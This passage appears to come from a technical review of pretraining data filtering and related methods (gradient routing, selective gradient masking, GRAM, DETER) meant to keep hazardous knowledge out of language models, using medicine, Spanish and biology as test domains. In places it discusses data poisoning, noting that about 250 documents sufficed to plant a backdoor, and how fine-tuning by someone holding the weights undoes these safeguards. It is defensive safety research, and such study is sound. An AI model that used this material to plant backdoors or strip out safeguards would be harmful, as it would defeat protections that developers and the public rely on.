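The other two methods are the two forms of token filtering. Masking leaves the flagged words out of the loss, but the model still reads a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and can work out something about what a catheter is from how the rest of the text refers to it. Removal replaces the flagged words with a blank marker, so the model can't read them, but the remaining text has gaps.

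Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters on text filtered at many different thresholds. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the models' performance on biology less than document filtering did.

The comparison across sizes used the best classifiers, each at the threshold that maximised its F1 score. Recall should therefore have stayed about the same while the corpus grew 30-fold along with the model, as it would if a developer kept the same filter for a larger successor.

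### Turning a difference in loss into a difference in compute

A filtered model's loss on medical text is hard to interpret by itself, because the importance of a loss of 2.7 instead of 2.4 depends on how much compute it takes to get from 2.7 to 2.4. Rathi and Radford therefore calculated the *effective compute slowdown*, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

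They plotted medical loss against training compute for the unfiltered models on log-log axes and joined the points with straight lines. They then found the compute at which this line reached the filtered model's loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that figure.

Suppose that unfiltered models of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters have medical losses of 3.00, 2.40 and 1.92, and that filtering adds 0.30 to the loss of the two larger models. In compute-optimal training, a model ten times larger also trains on ten times as much text, so it takes 100 times the compute. The filtered 1-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.70, which is 47% of the way from 3.00 to 2.40 on a logarithmic scale. By interpolation, an unfiltered model would reach that loss with 100^0.47, or about 8.8, times the compute of the 100-million-parameter model. The filtered model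 used 100 times the compute of the 100-million-parameter model, so the slowdown is 100/8.8, or about 11.

| Parameters | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Size of an unfiltered model with the same loss as the filtered one | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.40 | 2.70 | 300 million | 11 |
| 10 billion | 1.92 | 2.22 | 2.2 billion | 20 |

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the slowdown rose with model size for every method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. A slowdown of 30 means the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters would.

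The same conversion for token removal gives an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, well below the 61 million of the smallest model tested. The tested models span only about a 900-fold difference in compute, so the 7,000-fold slowdown depends on extending the unfiltered curve past its smallest model. Token removal clearly had a much larger effect than document filtering, but its 7,000-fold estimate is less certain than the 30-fold estimate for document filtering.

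### Filtered models still improve with size

In the invented example, the slowdown nearly doubles from the smaller model to the larger one. The filtered model's loss falls from 2.70 to 2.22, and the unfiltered model's loss falls by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.30. The slowdown rises because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so the same gap corresponds to more compute at the larger size.

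More generally, if the unfiltered loss falls with compute C as C^−a and the filtered loss as C^−b, the slowdown is proportional to

C^(1 − b/a)

The slowdown rises with size whenever b is smaller than a. The filtered models stop learning about the subject only if b is zero.

Rathi and Radford's curves show that b was above zero. Loss on medical text fell as their filtered models grew, even though the filter presumably missed about the same share of medical text at every size. The drop was less steep than for the unfiltered models.

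Glarou and Jaggi repeated the document-filtering part of the experiment with a stricter filter. It removed the most medical fifth of the corpus and had 99% recall and 45% precision on their test set. They measured the loss on the correct answers to medical exam questions and on articles from PubMed, a medical archive. The table shows how much higher the loss was for the filtered model than for an unfiltered model of the same size.

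| Parameters | Extra loss on medical answers | Extra loss on PubMed articles |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | not reported |
| 224 million | 1.24 | not reported |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.23 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.21 |

The gap in loss stayed about the same as the models grew ninefold. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, because a constant gap in loss can go with a rising compute slowdown, as in the invented example. The conclusion depends on the measure, since filtering's effect would probably have grown with model size if measured in compute instead of loss.

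Neither experiment can show what happens when only a handful of documents get past a filter, because medicine is so common. If documents average 1,000 tokens and about 18% are medical, Rathi and Radford's largest model would have trained on about 6.5 million medical documents without a filter. Their document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94. If its recall was also 94%, it missed roughly 400,000 of them, and about 13,000 even in the smallest model's corpus. If medicine makes up about 9% of the text, as Glarou and Jaggi's precision figure implies, their filter would have missed about 2,000 documents for their smallest model and 19,000 for their largest. These counts are all far above the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor. The number of missed documents never went from too few to just enough, so the experiments can't detect a threshold at which a fixed recall stops working.

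### Answers to medical questions

Masking also makes loss a biased measure. A model that has never been trained to produce medical words gives them low probabilities, even if it has learned what they mean from the surrounding text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, so they also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical questions, after training them to answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects.

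On two sets of four-option medical exam questions, all the filtered models scored near chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on science and humanities questions, except for a slight drop in biology after token filtering. Rathi and Radford then asked the models questions that people often search for online, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Answers from the token-filtered models were about four times less likely to be relevant and coherent, and ten times less likely to be correct, though a figure caption gives three times and up to 20 times. Document filtering did less damage. One filtered model answered fluently but wrongly that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

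These tests make it more likely that filtering removed real knowledge rather than just the ability to predict medical words. But they don't show how the effect changes with model size, because Rathi and Radford gave them only to the largest models. In early experiments, the smaller models did so badly on the questions even without filtering that filtering made no visible difference. The claim that filtering gets stronger with size therefore depends entirely on loss measurements.

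Glarou and Jaggi found that a filtered model can match an unfiltered model's loss on medical text without gaining medical knowledge. They fine-tuned their filtered models on PubMed articles until the loss on other PubMed articles matched the unfiltered model's, which took only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens, or about three updates. The models were then no better at medical questions than before, and in the 521-million-parameter model the extra loss on correct answers rose from 1.37 to 1.54. The models had probably learned how medical articles are written without learning much medicine. Rathi and Radford's measure should be less vulnerable to this problem because they counted the loss only on medical tokens.

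A developer may also want a filtered model to recognise questions on the filtered subject so that it can refuse them. Rathi and Radford found that small token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling medical tokens from others, but that the difference shrank as the models grew. After refusal training, the largest model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

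### A filter that doesn't have to guess

A filtered model might improve with size because it learns from text the filter missed, or because it infers more from the text the developer chose to keep. Language-model experiments can't easily separate these explanations, because nobody knows exactly which documents a classifier missed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) avoids most of this problem by using a database that records which organism each protein comes from.

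Protein language models train on the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, as ordinary language models train on text. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, after removing all proteins labelled as viral from the training data. One test measured the correlation between a model's ranking of the effects of mutations and laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both.

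Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found. Maiwald and colleagues attribute this to the unfiltered models improving faster. They report that Roland and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The filtered protein models still improved on viral proteins by about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. The filter had removed nearly everything with a viral label, so most of this gain probably came from related proteins that the filter left in. Some of the improvement that Rathi and Radford saw in their filtered models may likewise have come from biology and other permitted text, in which case better recall would not have prevented it.

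All the protein models trained on the same 315 billion tokens, so these results show the effect of size alone, not of a corpus that grows with the model.

### Varying recall directly

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, come closest to testing recall itself at different model sizes. They trained models to predict chess moves and used masking to withhold a chosen share of the examples of one skill, getting out of check, which is needed on about 7% of boards. Masking 90% of these moves is like using a token filter with 90% recall, though one that misses examples at random.

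They compared models at equal *background loss*, the loss on everything except the withheld examples, which is a measure of how good the model is in general. Their formula uses odds, the probability that the model makes a legal move out of check divided by the probability that it doesn't. If recall is r, the odds are

O = (1 − r) O_all + r O_none

where O_all is the odds for a model that trained on all the examples of the skill and O_none the odds for one that trained on none, both at the same background loss. Even the second model has some skill, because the rest of the games teach it how the pieces move.

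How much the rest of the games contribute depends on how far the model has progressed. O_none was about 13% of O_all at a background loss of 2.8, early in training, and about 1.5% at a loss of 1.85. The table gives the filtered model's odds as a share of the unfiltered model's at these two stages, calculated with the formula.

| Recall | Early (loss of 2.8) | Late (loss of 1.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
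| 99% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 13% | 1.5% |

Filtering sets the later model back further at every level of recall, the same trend Rathi and Radford found. But recall also matters more for the later model. For the earlier model, a filter with 99% recall works nearly as well as a perfect one, because most of the remaining skill comes from other text. For the later model, the missed 1% leaves the odds about 1.7 times higher than a perfect filter would.

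The formula also gives the recall that a developer needs to keep the odds below some limit O\*:

r > (O_all − O\*) / (O_all − O_none)

Suppose the limit is odds of 1, meaning that the model succeeds half the time. If an unfiltered model has odds of 5 early in training, O_none is 0.65 and the filter needs 92% recall. If the odds are 50 later in training, O_none is 0.74 and the filter needs about 99.5% recall. If the odds rise to 70, O_none is above 1 and even a perfect filter is not enough. The odds of 5, 50 and 70 are invented, but the ratios between O_none and O_all are measured. In this account, filtering gets stronger relative to the unfiltered model, but the recall needed to keep the skill below a fixed level still rises.

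Model size affects filtering here only because larger models reach lower losses. Marosi and Antal trained chess models of 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters and found that 90% masking delayed learning of the masked skill by about the same amount at every size. To reach a given level of skill, a filtered model needed a background loss 0.29 to 0.49 lower than an unfiltered model did. This delay changed by at most 0.03 for each tenfold increase in size. A larger model with the same filter can therefore overcome the delay by becoming good enough at everything else.

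In the formula, the effect depends on the share of examples that the filter misses, whereas in the poisoning experiments the number of documents mattered more. This may be because checks are very common in chess, so many examples remain even when 99% are masked. The formula may not apply to an item that appears only a few times in the corpus.

The formula is also less accurate outside chess. When Marosi and Antal withheld 70% of the examples that state a country's capital from web-text models of 7 billion parameters, it predicted the result with an error smaller than the difference between two training runs. But for six other skills, including some in the board game Othello and in a notation for molecules, the same formula without fitted constants was off by a factor of 1.3 to 5.5 in the odds. It described them better when fitted to each skill.

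They also tested how quickly the models learned from the withheld examples once these were added back. At its most advanced stage, a chess model that had never trained on them needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed to reach the same skill, or 3% to 7.5% if we count the steps that restored the training procedure's internal state. The number of tokens needed fell steeply as the models improved in general. Learning a made-up rule of equal difficulty from the same starting point took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens, so much of the reduction was specific to the withheld skill, which the models had already partly learned from the other games.

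The chess models also show that a high loss can hide what a model has learned. The 64-million-parameter model that never trained on replies to check put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for an unfiltered model. But when there were several legal replies, the one it rated most likely matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the unfiltered model and 30% by chance. If token masking works similarly on medical text, the very large slowdowns may partly measure a tendency to avoid medical words, which a few examples could undo.

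These results suggest that n\* falls as a filtered model progresses, because the model has already learned most of what the missing examples would teach. However, the returned examples were concentrated, whereas missed documents are scattered through the corpus, and the model may forget one before training reaches the next.

### Mislabelled tokens

Rathi and Radford also studied how much classifier quality matters. They randomly flipped some of the labels from their best token classifier and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting text. The classifier's labels differed from their reference labels on 11% of tokens before any flips, and flipping 5% of the labels raised this error rate to about 15%.

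The first few errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors made less difference. We would expect this pattern if missed tokens cause most of the loss in effectiveness, because the first few misses multiply the amount of medical text the model trains on and later ones add proportionally less.

But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of recall alone, because flipping labels produces both misses and false alarms. If 100 of every 1,000 tokens are medical, flipping 5% of perfect labels puts 5 medical tokens back into training and hides 45 harmless ones. The misses are also scattered single tokens, which probably teach a model less than whole missed passages would. A developer therefore can't use the curve to work out how much less effective filtering would be if recall fell from 99% to 98%.

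Another of their experiments varies recall more directly, though crudely. They started masking 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning, which limits recall over the whole run to at most 60%, and filtering was about ten times less effective. Filtering for the rest of training did not undo what the model had learned in the first part.

### Lowering the threshold as models grow

Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can make up for the harmless text that an aggressive filter discards, and their threshold experiment gives this some support. Large enough models came closer to the ideal of little medical knowledge and much knowledge of everything else when they were trained on heavily filtered text. But the largest model tested had only 521 million parameters.

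Glarou and Jaggi's results give less reason to expect larger models to make up for what filtering removes, at least in neighbouring subjects. At the threshold that maximised F1, their classifier would have missed 15% of medical documents, so they removed far more text to cut the miss rate to 1%. On correct answers to biology questions, the filtered models' loss exceeded the unfiltered models' by 0.49, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.44, in order of size from 113 million to 1 billion parameters. The damage to biology therefore did not clearly shrink as the models grew. In other subjects the difference was never more than 0.1.

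Better classifiers would reduce this trade-off. When Rathi and Radford fixed the share of removed tokens at 20%, more accurate token classifiers made better filters. A larger token classifier could also outperform the weak classifier whose labels it was trained on, but document classifiers could not. However, all their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building its most capable model yet has no stronger model to label the data, so recall could be harder to raise at the sizes where it may matter most.

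### A trend that could reverse

Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might be U-shaped. Filtered models would then fall further behind unfiltered ones up to some size, and larger filtered models would catch up by learning from the few samples the filter missed. Rathi and Radford also mention that a model could learn from a few examples it finds with a search tool, which better filter recall wouldn't prevent.

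The threshold account from earlier sections predicts this shape for a single item. In the worked example with n\* at 250, a filter with 99% recall delayed learning from 1.25 billion parameters to 125 billion. Below that range neither a filtered nor an unfiltered model learns the item, and above it both do, so the filter makes a difference only in between. An experiment on models near the lower end of this range would show filtering becoming effective as models grow, but not that it stops working at larger sizes.

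With many items, the average can keep improving while the filter is already failing on some of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 facts, the number of documents about each fact was proportional to one over its rank. If n\* is 250 and recall is 98%, the models learn the following numbers of facts:

| Parameters | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
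| 100 billion | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 106 | 2 | 104 |
| 10 trillion | 1,000 | 21 | 979 |

The difference widens at every step, so by that measure filtering works better on larger models. But the trillion-parameter filtered model has learned two facts that the smaller filtered models had not, and the filter has failed if those two facts are enough to cause harm. These numbers are invented and assume a constant n\*. If n\* fell as models grew, the filtered model would learn its first facts at a smaller size.

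None of the experiments went far enough to find such a turning point. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, about 900 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion. Marosi and Antal reached 7 billion, and O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models at only one size, 6.9 billion. Finding the turning point would require training models of several sizes, varying the filter's recall at each size, and choosing a subject rare enough that the filter misses only tens or hundreds of documents.

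Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if the trend reverses. A filtered model that could still work out dangerous answers would probably have to reason about them at length in writing. A classifier monitoring its output would then have much more text in which to detect the attempt than if the model had recalled a short answer from memory.

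## Can training methods make up for the documents a filter misses?

When a filter misses a hazardous document, the model trains on it like any other. Some researchers have looked for training methods that make a model learn less from such documents. One approach steers the hazardous knowledge into a small part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Another trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. Both approaches use the hazardous documents that the filter did find, which a developer would otherwise throw away. If they work, a developer could use a filter with lower recall.

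### A part of the network to delete

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets the developer choose which parameters each example changes. The model still uses the whole network to make its prediction, but a mask then stops the gradient from reaching some of the parameters.

They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added extra neurons to some layers and set up the masks so that selected words in the tree stories mainly changed those neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

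Plain filtering was the most robust to later retraining when every tree story was labeled. When only some were labeled and the rest were treated as ordinary stories, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to model tree stories than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 tree stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse on other stories, and this effect grew as the researchers routed more text.

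*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) introduces a variant called Selective Gradient Masking, which is unrelated to the masking in token filtering that leaves words out of the loss. In every layer, the method reserves for the target domain a few neurons and a few attention heads, which let a model draw on earlier words. The label on each text determines how the model trains on it.

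| Label | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Uncertain, or no label | Whole network | Whole network |
| Confidently harmless | All but the reserved part | All but the reserved part |

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. Training on text confidently labeled harmless prepares the rest of the network to work without that part. Most of the hazardous documents that a classifier misses fall in the middle row, where training on them can change any part of the network.

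The two methods also block updates differently. Cloud and colleagues stopped the gradient inside the network, which distorted the updates to other parameters. Shilov and colleagues calculated the gradient normally and then discarded the changes to parameters outside the reserved part. Their method did less harm to the model's other abilities, and less of the target knowledge ended up outside the reserved part.

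### Why missed documents affect the deleted part most

Cloud and colleagues noticed that routing some of the text on a subject also seemed to capture what the model learned from the rest, an effect they call *absorption*. If the labels catch 80 of 100 Spanish stories, the reserved neurons learn Spanish words and grammar from those 80. When the model reaches one of the other 20, these neurons are active and already predict much of it. Training changes weights only to correct errors, and few errors remain, so the rest of the network gets little training in Spanish.

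Absorption can extend beyond the labelled material. In a model of 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely associated with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In a model of 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology and deleted the neurons that had received them. They then repaired the model with some ordinary text and retrained it on two documents from WMDP's unwanted collection. Its loss on that collection was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 words, the increase on the unwanted collection was 0.17. However, the deletion had initially raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.94, more than on the virology text, and two documents is very little retraining.

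The reserved part probably has to be active while the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that has a target component for target text and a general component for other text, and runs only one at a time. Unlabelled tree stories went to the general component, which learned from them, so deleting the target component removed nothing unless every tree story had a label.

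Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They gave a trained model Spanish and English stories without masks and measured how strongly each story would change the two parts of the network. Spanish stories would mainly change the reserved part. But they would change the rest of the network almost as strongly as English stories would, although little Spanish knowledge seems to build up there. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes, which they did not measure, matters as well as the size.

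### Hiding some of the Spanish

The Spanish stories come from the closest thing to a direct test of recall under these methods. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to translate all of TinyStories, a set of simple English stories, into Spanish. They trained models of 64 million parameters on both versions, 1.2 billion tokens in total, with Spanish as the target domain. Since they knew which stories were Spanish, they could hide a chosen share of them among the unlabelled text to simulate a classifier that misses that share. For comparison, they trained filtered models on everything except the labelled Spanish, including the hidden stories.

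The filtered models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly once a few Spanish stories got through the filter. With gradient routing and gradient masking, it fell much more slowly as the hidden share rose. Gradient masking gave the highest Spanish loss of the three methods at every hidden share above zero. It also damaged the model's English less than gradient routing did.

With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the model trained with gradient masking ended up almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had trained on none. Its final English was worse than the filtered model's, about as good as that model's had been 80% of the way through training. When Shilov and colleagues varied false alarms as well as misses, gradient masking had its clearest advantage over filtering at recall between 40% and 80%, and filtering matched it only at perfect recall.

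The material in this experiment was common. Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens, so even 1% of it is 7.2 million tokens, 17 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. The steep drop for filtering shows that a model can learn a good deal of a language from a hundredth of the available text, but not how quickly it learns a single procedure from a handful of pages.

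### Leakage, and what it would do to the recall a filter needs

To measure how much a model learned from the hidden text, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach any given loss. With 20% of the Spanish hidden, or 144 million tokens, the model with gradient masking had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. *Leakage* is this equivalent number of tokens divided by the number hidden, here about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is always 1, because a filtered model learns from missed text in the ordinary way.

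Leakage can go straight into the earlier formula for the recall a filter needs. If λ is the leakage, a missed document counts as only λ of an exposure, and the condition becomes

r > 1 − n\*/(λH)

For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was hidden. The table applies those values to the worked example's trillion-parameter model, whose corpus holds 200,000 hazardous documents.

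| n\* | Filter alone | Leakage of 0.02 | Leakage of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 99.875% | 93.75% | 75% |
| 14 | 99.993% | 99.65% | 98.6% |

If these values held for hazardous text at that scale, the recall that filters already reach on some kinds of text would be enough in three of the four cases with gradient masking. However, constant leakage only delays the need for higher recall. With leakage at 0.02, the same recall would be enough for a corpus 50 times larger, but beyond that size recall would have to rise again. If n\* is constant, leakage would have to fall in inverse proportion to corpus size for one filter to work at every size.

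Shilov and colleagues trained models of about 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, each on a compute-optimal amount of text, and found that larger models leaked less whatever share of the Spanish text was left unlabelled. The reserved part stayed at 64 neurons per layer and one attention head, so its share of the neurons fell from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest. The larger models also had more labelled Spanish to train the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with the poisoning results of Souly and colleagues, which imply that a plain filter has to become more accurate as models grow.

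The leakage figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if some knowledge of Spanish remains. The researchers corrected for this in their other Spanish tests by training one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary, but they omitted the correction from the leakage measurements to make model sizes easier to compare.

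Treating λ as a discount on each missed document also assumes that leakage is uniform across the target domain. A loss averaged over Spanish stories can't show whether a few specific facts leaked in full.

### Biology in Wikipedia

Because real classifiers make errors that experimenters don't control, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. The target domain was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels apply to whole articles, so an article labelled as medicine or geography may contain a lot of biology.

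The experiment compared gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Each entry in the table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A negative entry means the method reached a lower loss than the unfiltered model.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
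|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Gradient masking removed at least as much biology as the strict filter and harmed the neighbouring subjects less. On general subjects it set the model back by 5% (the paper also gives 6%), whereas the filtered models gained because additional general text replaced what the filter had removed.

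Compute penalties of 95%, 96% and 99% correspond to slowdowns by factors of 20, 25 and 100, the measure Rathi and Radford used. The factor of 100 is less certain because a 99% penalty lies outside the range that Shilov and colleagues measured. The smallest model they used to relate loss to compute took about 1.8% as much compute as the full-sized one.

They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. The model with gradient masking took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the weakly filtered one took 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the target subject, took only 13 million.

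Gradient masking made the model more resistant to fine-tuning partly by damaging it in general. The researchers compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one whose training they had stopped early, at the same loss on general subjects, and the two took about equally long to recover. The masked model recovered faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had hidden some of its knowledge of biology instead of removing it.

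### Missing labels in a larger model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design, GRAM, on larger models and rarer target text. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every target domain, and the developer can switch each module off separately. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module and sometimes the shared network. Unlabeled text updates the shared network and all the modules.

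They trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains, including virology and cybersecurity. In one test, they removed the labels from half of all the training data. Each model's score was the fraction of training an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss on the removed domains. The filtered model scored 0.85, so a filter that misses half the target text leaves the model nearly as capable in those domains as no filter would. GRAM scored 0.60, a clear improvement, but its model still did as well on the target domains as an unfiltered one stopped three fifths of the way through training.

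A module trained on 20 million labelled tokens therefore seems to absorb much less than the reserved part did in the Spanish experiment, where hiding a fifth or two fifths of the text made little difference. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Spanish has its own vocabulary, while virology papers share most of their words with other science, and the Spanish model also had hundreds of millions of labelled tokens.

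Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As in the earlier filtering experiments, larger models fell further behind the unfiltered model on the removed domain, though the team notes that they still did better on it than smaller models in absolute terms. In these runs all the data had correct labels, so the results can't show whether larger models leak less.

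### Training against the target domain

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, filters medical documents out of the corpus, then applies *gradient ascent* to some of the most medical ones once every 50 steps of pretraining. Gradient ascent changes the weights to make the correct next token less probable. These extra steps add about 2% to the training compute.

The PubMed fine-tuning test described earlier measured how hard each method was to undo. The table gives the number of tokens, in millions, that each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles.

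| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU after filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering did, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting there than at the smaller sizes. DETER also did more damage than filtering. The DETER model's loss on correct answers to general questions was 0.16 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.03 for the filtered model. On biology, it was 0.59 above, compared with 0.44.

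The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. Glarou and Jaggi also kept fine-tuning the two largest models until they had used 0.08% as much text as in the original training. At that point, the models with DETER still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones.

A high loss straight after training can also be misleading. In one version, suppression and ordinary training shared the same running averages of past gradients. The loss on medical text was then very high, but almost all of the increase disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps. With separate averages, the increase was much smaller but lasted longer.

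### What 100,000 tokens show about sample efficiency

The document-filtered models needed so little PubMed text that a developer might take the count for n\*. One hundred thousand tokens is about 80 web pages of the length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. The number of tokens needed fell by about a quarter as the models grew ninefold. We would expect a drop if larger models learn from fewer exposures, but this one is smaller than one update out of three or four, so it may only reflect that fine-tuning proceeds in coarse steps. If the number had fallen as fast as Xu and colleagues' recitation thresholds, it would have dropped by more than three quarters over the same range.

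As the previous section described, those tokens had probably taught the models the style of medical articles but very little medicine. Shilov and colleagues needed at least 85 million tokens, hundreds of times as many, to bring their filtered Wikipedia models back, but their target was quite different. Their unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of the same kind of biology articles as in the test, so the filtered models needed about two thirds as many tokens to catch up with it. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and was also new to PubMed's format.

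Fine-tuning also teaches a model much more efficiently than scattered exposure in pretraining, since no unrelated text separates the examples and they come last, when the model is most capable. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that reached the target with the fewest tokens, as an attacker would. By the earlier estimate, the filter let about 19,000 medical documents into the corpus of their largest model. At 1,000 tokens each, that is nearly 200 times as much text as the fine-tuning used, and the model was still behind the unfiltered one on PubMed.

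These fine-tuning counts are a good measure of how easily someone with the weights could undo a safeguard, but not of how many missed documents a model can safely train on. Eighty documents spread over a 20-billion-token corpus would probably teach the model much less than the same eighty at the end of training.

### What each method needs from the classifier

Filtering alone needs high recall, because nothing else limits what the model learns from missed documents. With gradient masking, the classifier has to find enough of the target text for the reserved part of the model to learn the subject. False positives do about as much harm as they do with filtering, because when the developer deletes the reserved part, the model loses what it learned from any harmless document that trained only that part. Gradient masking also needs text that is certainly harmless, which made up 10% to 25% of the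 retained text in the Spanish and Wikipedia experiments.

DETER uses the classifier at two thresholds. The filter used a low threshold to reach 99% recall. For the suppression steps, Glarou and Jaggi used a high one, with 94% precision and only 51% recall, because a harmless document in the suppression set would train the model against knowledge it should keep. Documents that the filter misses also score too low for the suppression set, so suppression can offset them only if its effect spreads to text outside that set. There is some evidence that it does, since suppression on web pages also made the models worse at PubMed articles and medical exam questions.

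Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's recall, but at 113 million parameters they tried suppression without a filter, which is like using a filter with zero recall. The model was harder to retrain than one with neither suppression nor filtering, but the trade-off against general ability was much worse than when they combined the two. They suspect that filtering matters more at larger sizes, where a model may have room to keep medical knowledge despite the suppression.

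| Method | Largest model tested | Largest model tested with labels deliberately missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | 700 million | 28 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 254 million | 64 million |
| GRAM | 5 billion | 800 million |
| DETER | 1 billion | not tested |

Nobody has measured how leakage changes with model size above 64 million parameters. GRAM's test with missing labels used a larger model, but only one size, so it can't show a trend.

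The errors in these tests were also mostly random. In the Spanish experiment, every hidden story resembled thousands of labelled ones. A real classifier often misses whole kinds of document, such as forum posts in slang or pages in another language, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The results with "California" and the 20 virology words suggest that a narrow set of labels can capture related material, but that material was close in meaning and in the same language. Gaber and colleagues found that facts learned in one language barely carry over to another, so neurons that learned a procedure from English pages might do little to absorb it from Korean ones.

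Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor removable modules can separate them. A poisoned document poses the opposite problem if its trigger appears nowhere else. The reserved part of the network would have learned nothing about the trigger from labelled text, so it would have no advantage in absorbing it, and the rest of the network could learn the backdoor as easily as if no part had been reserved.
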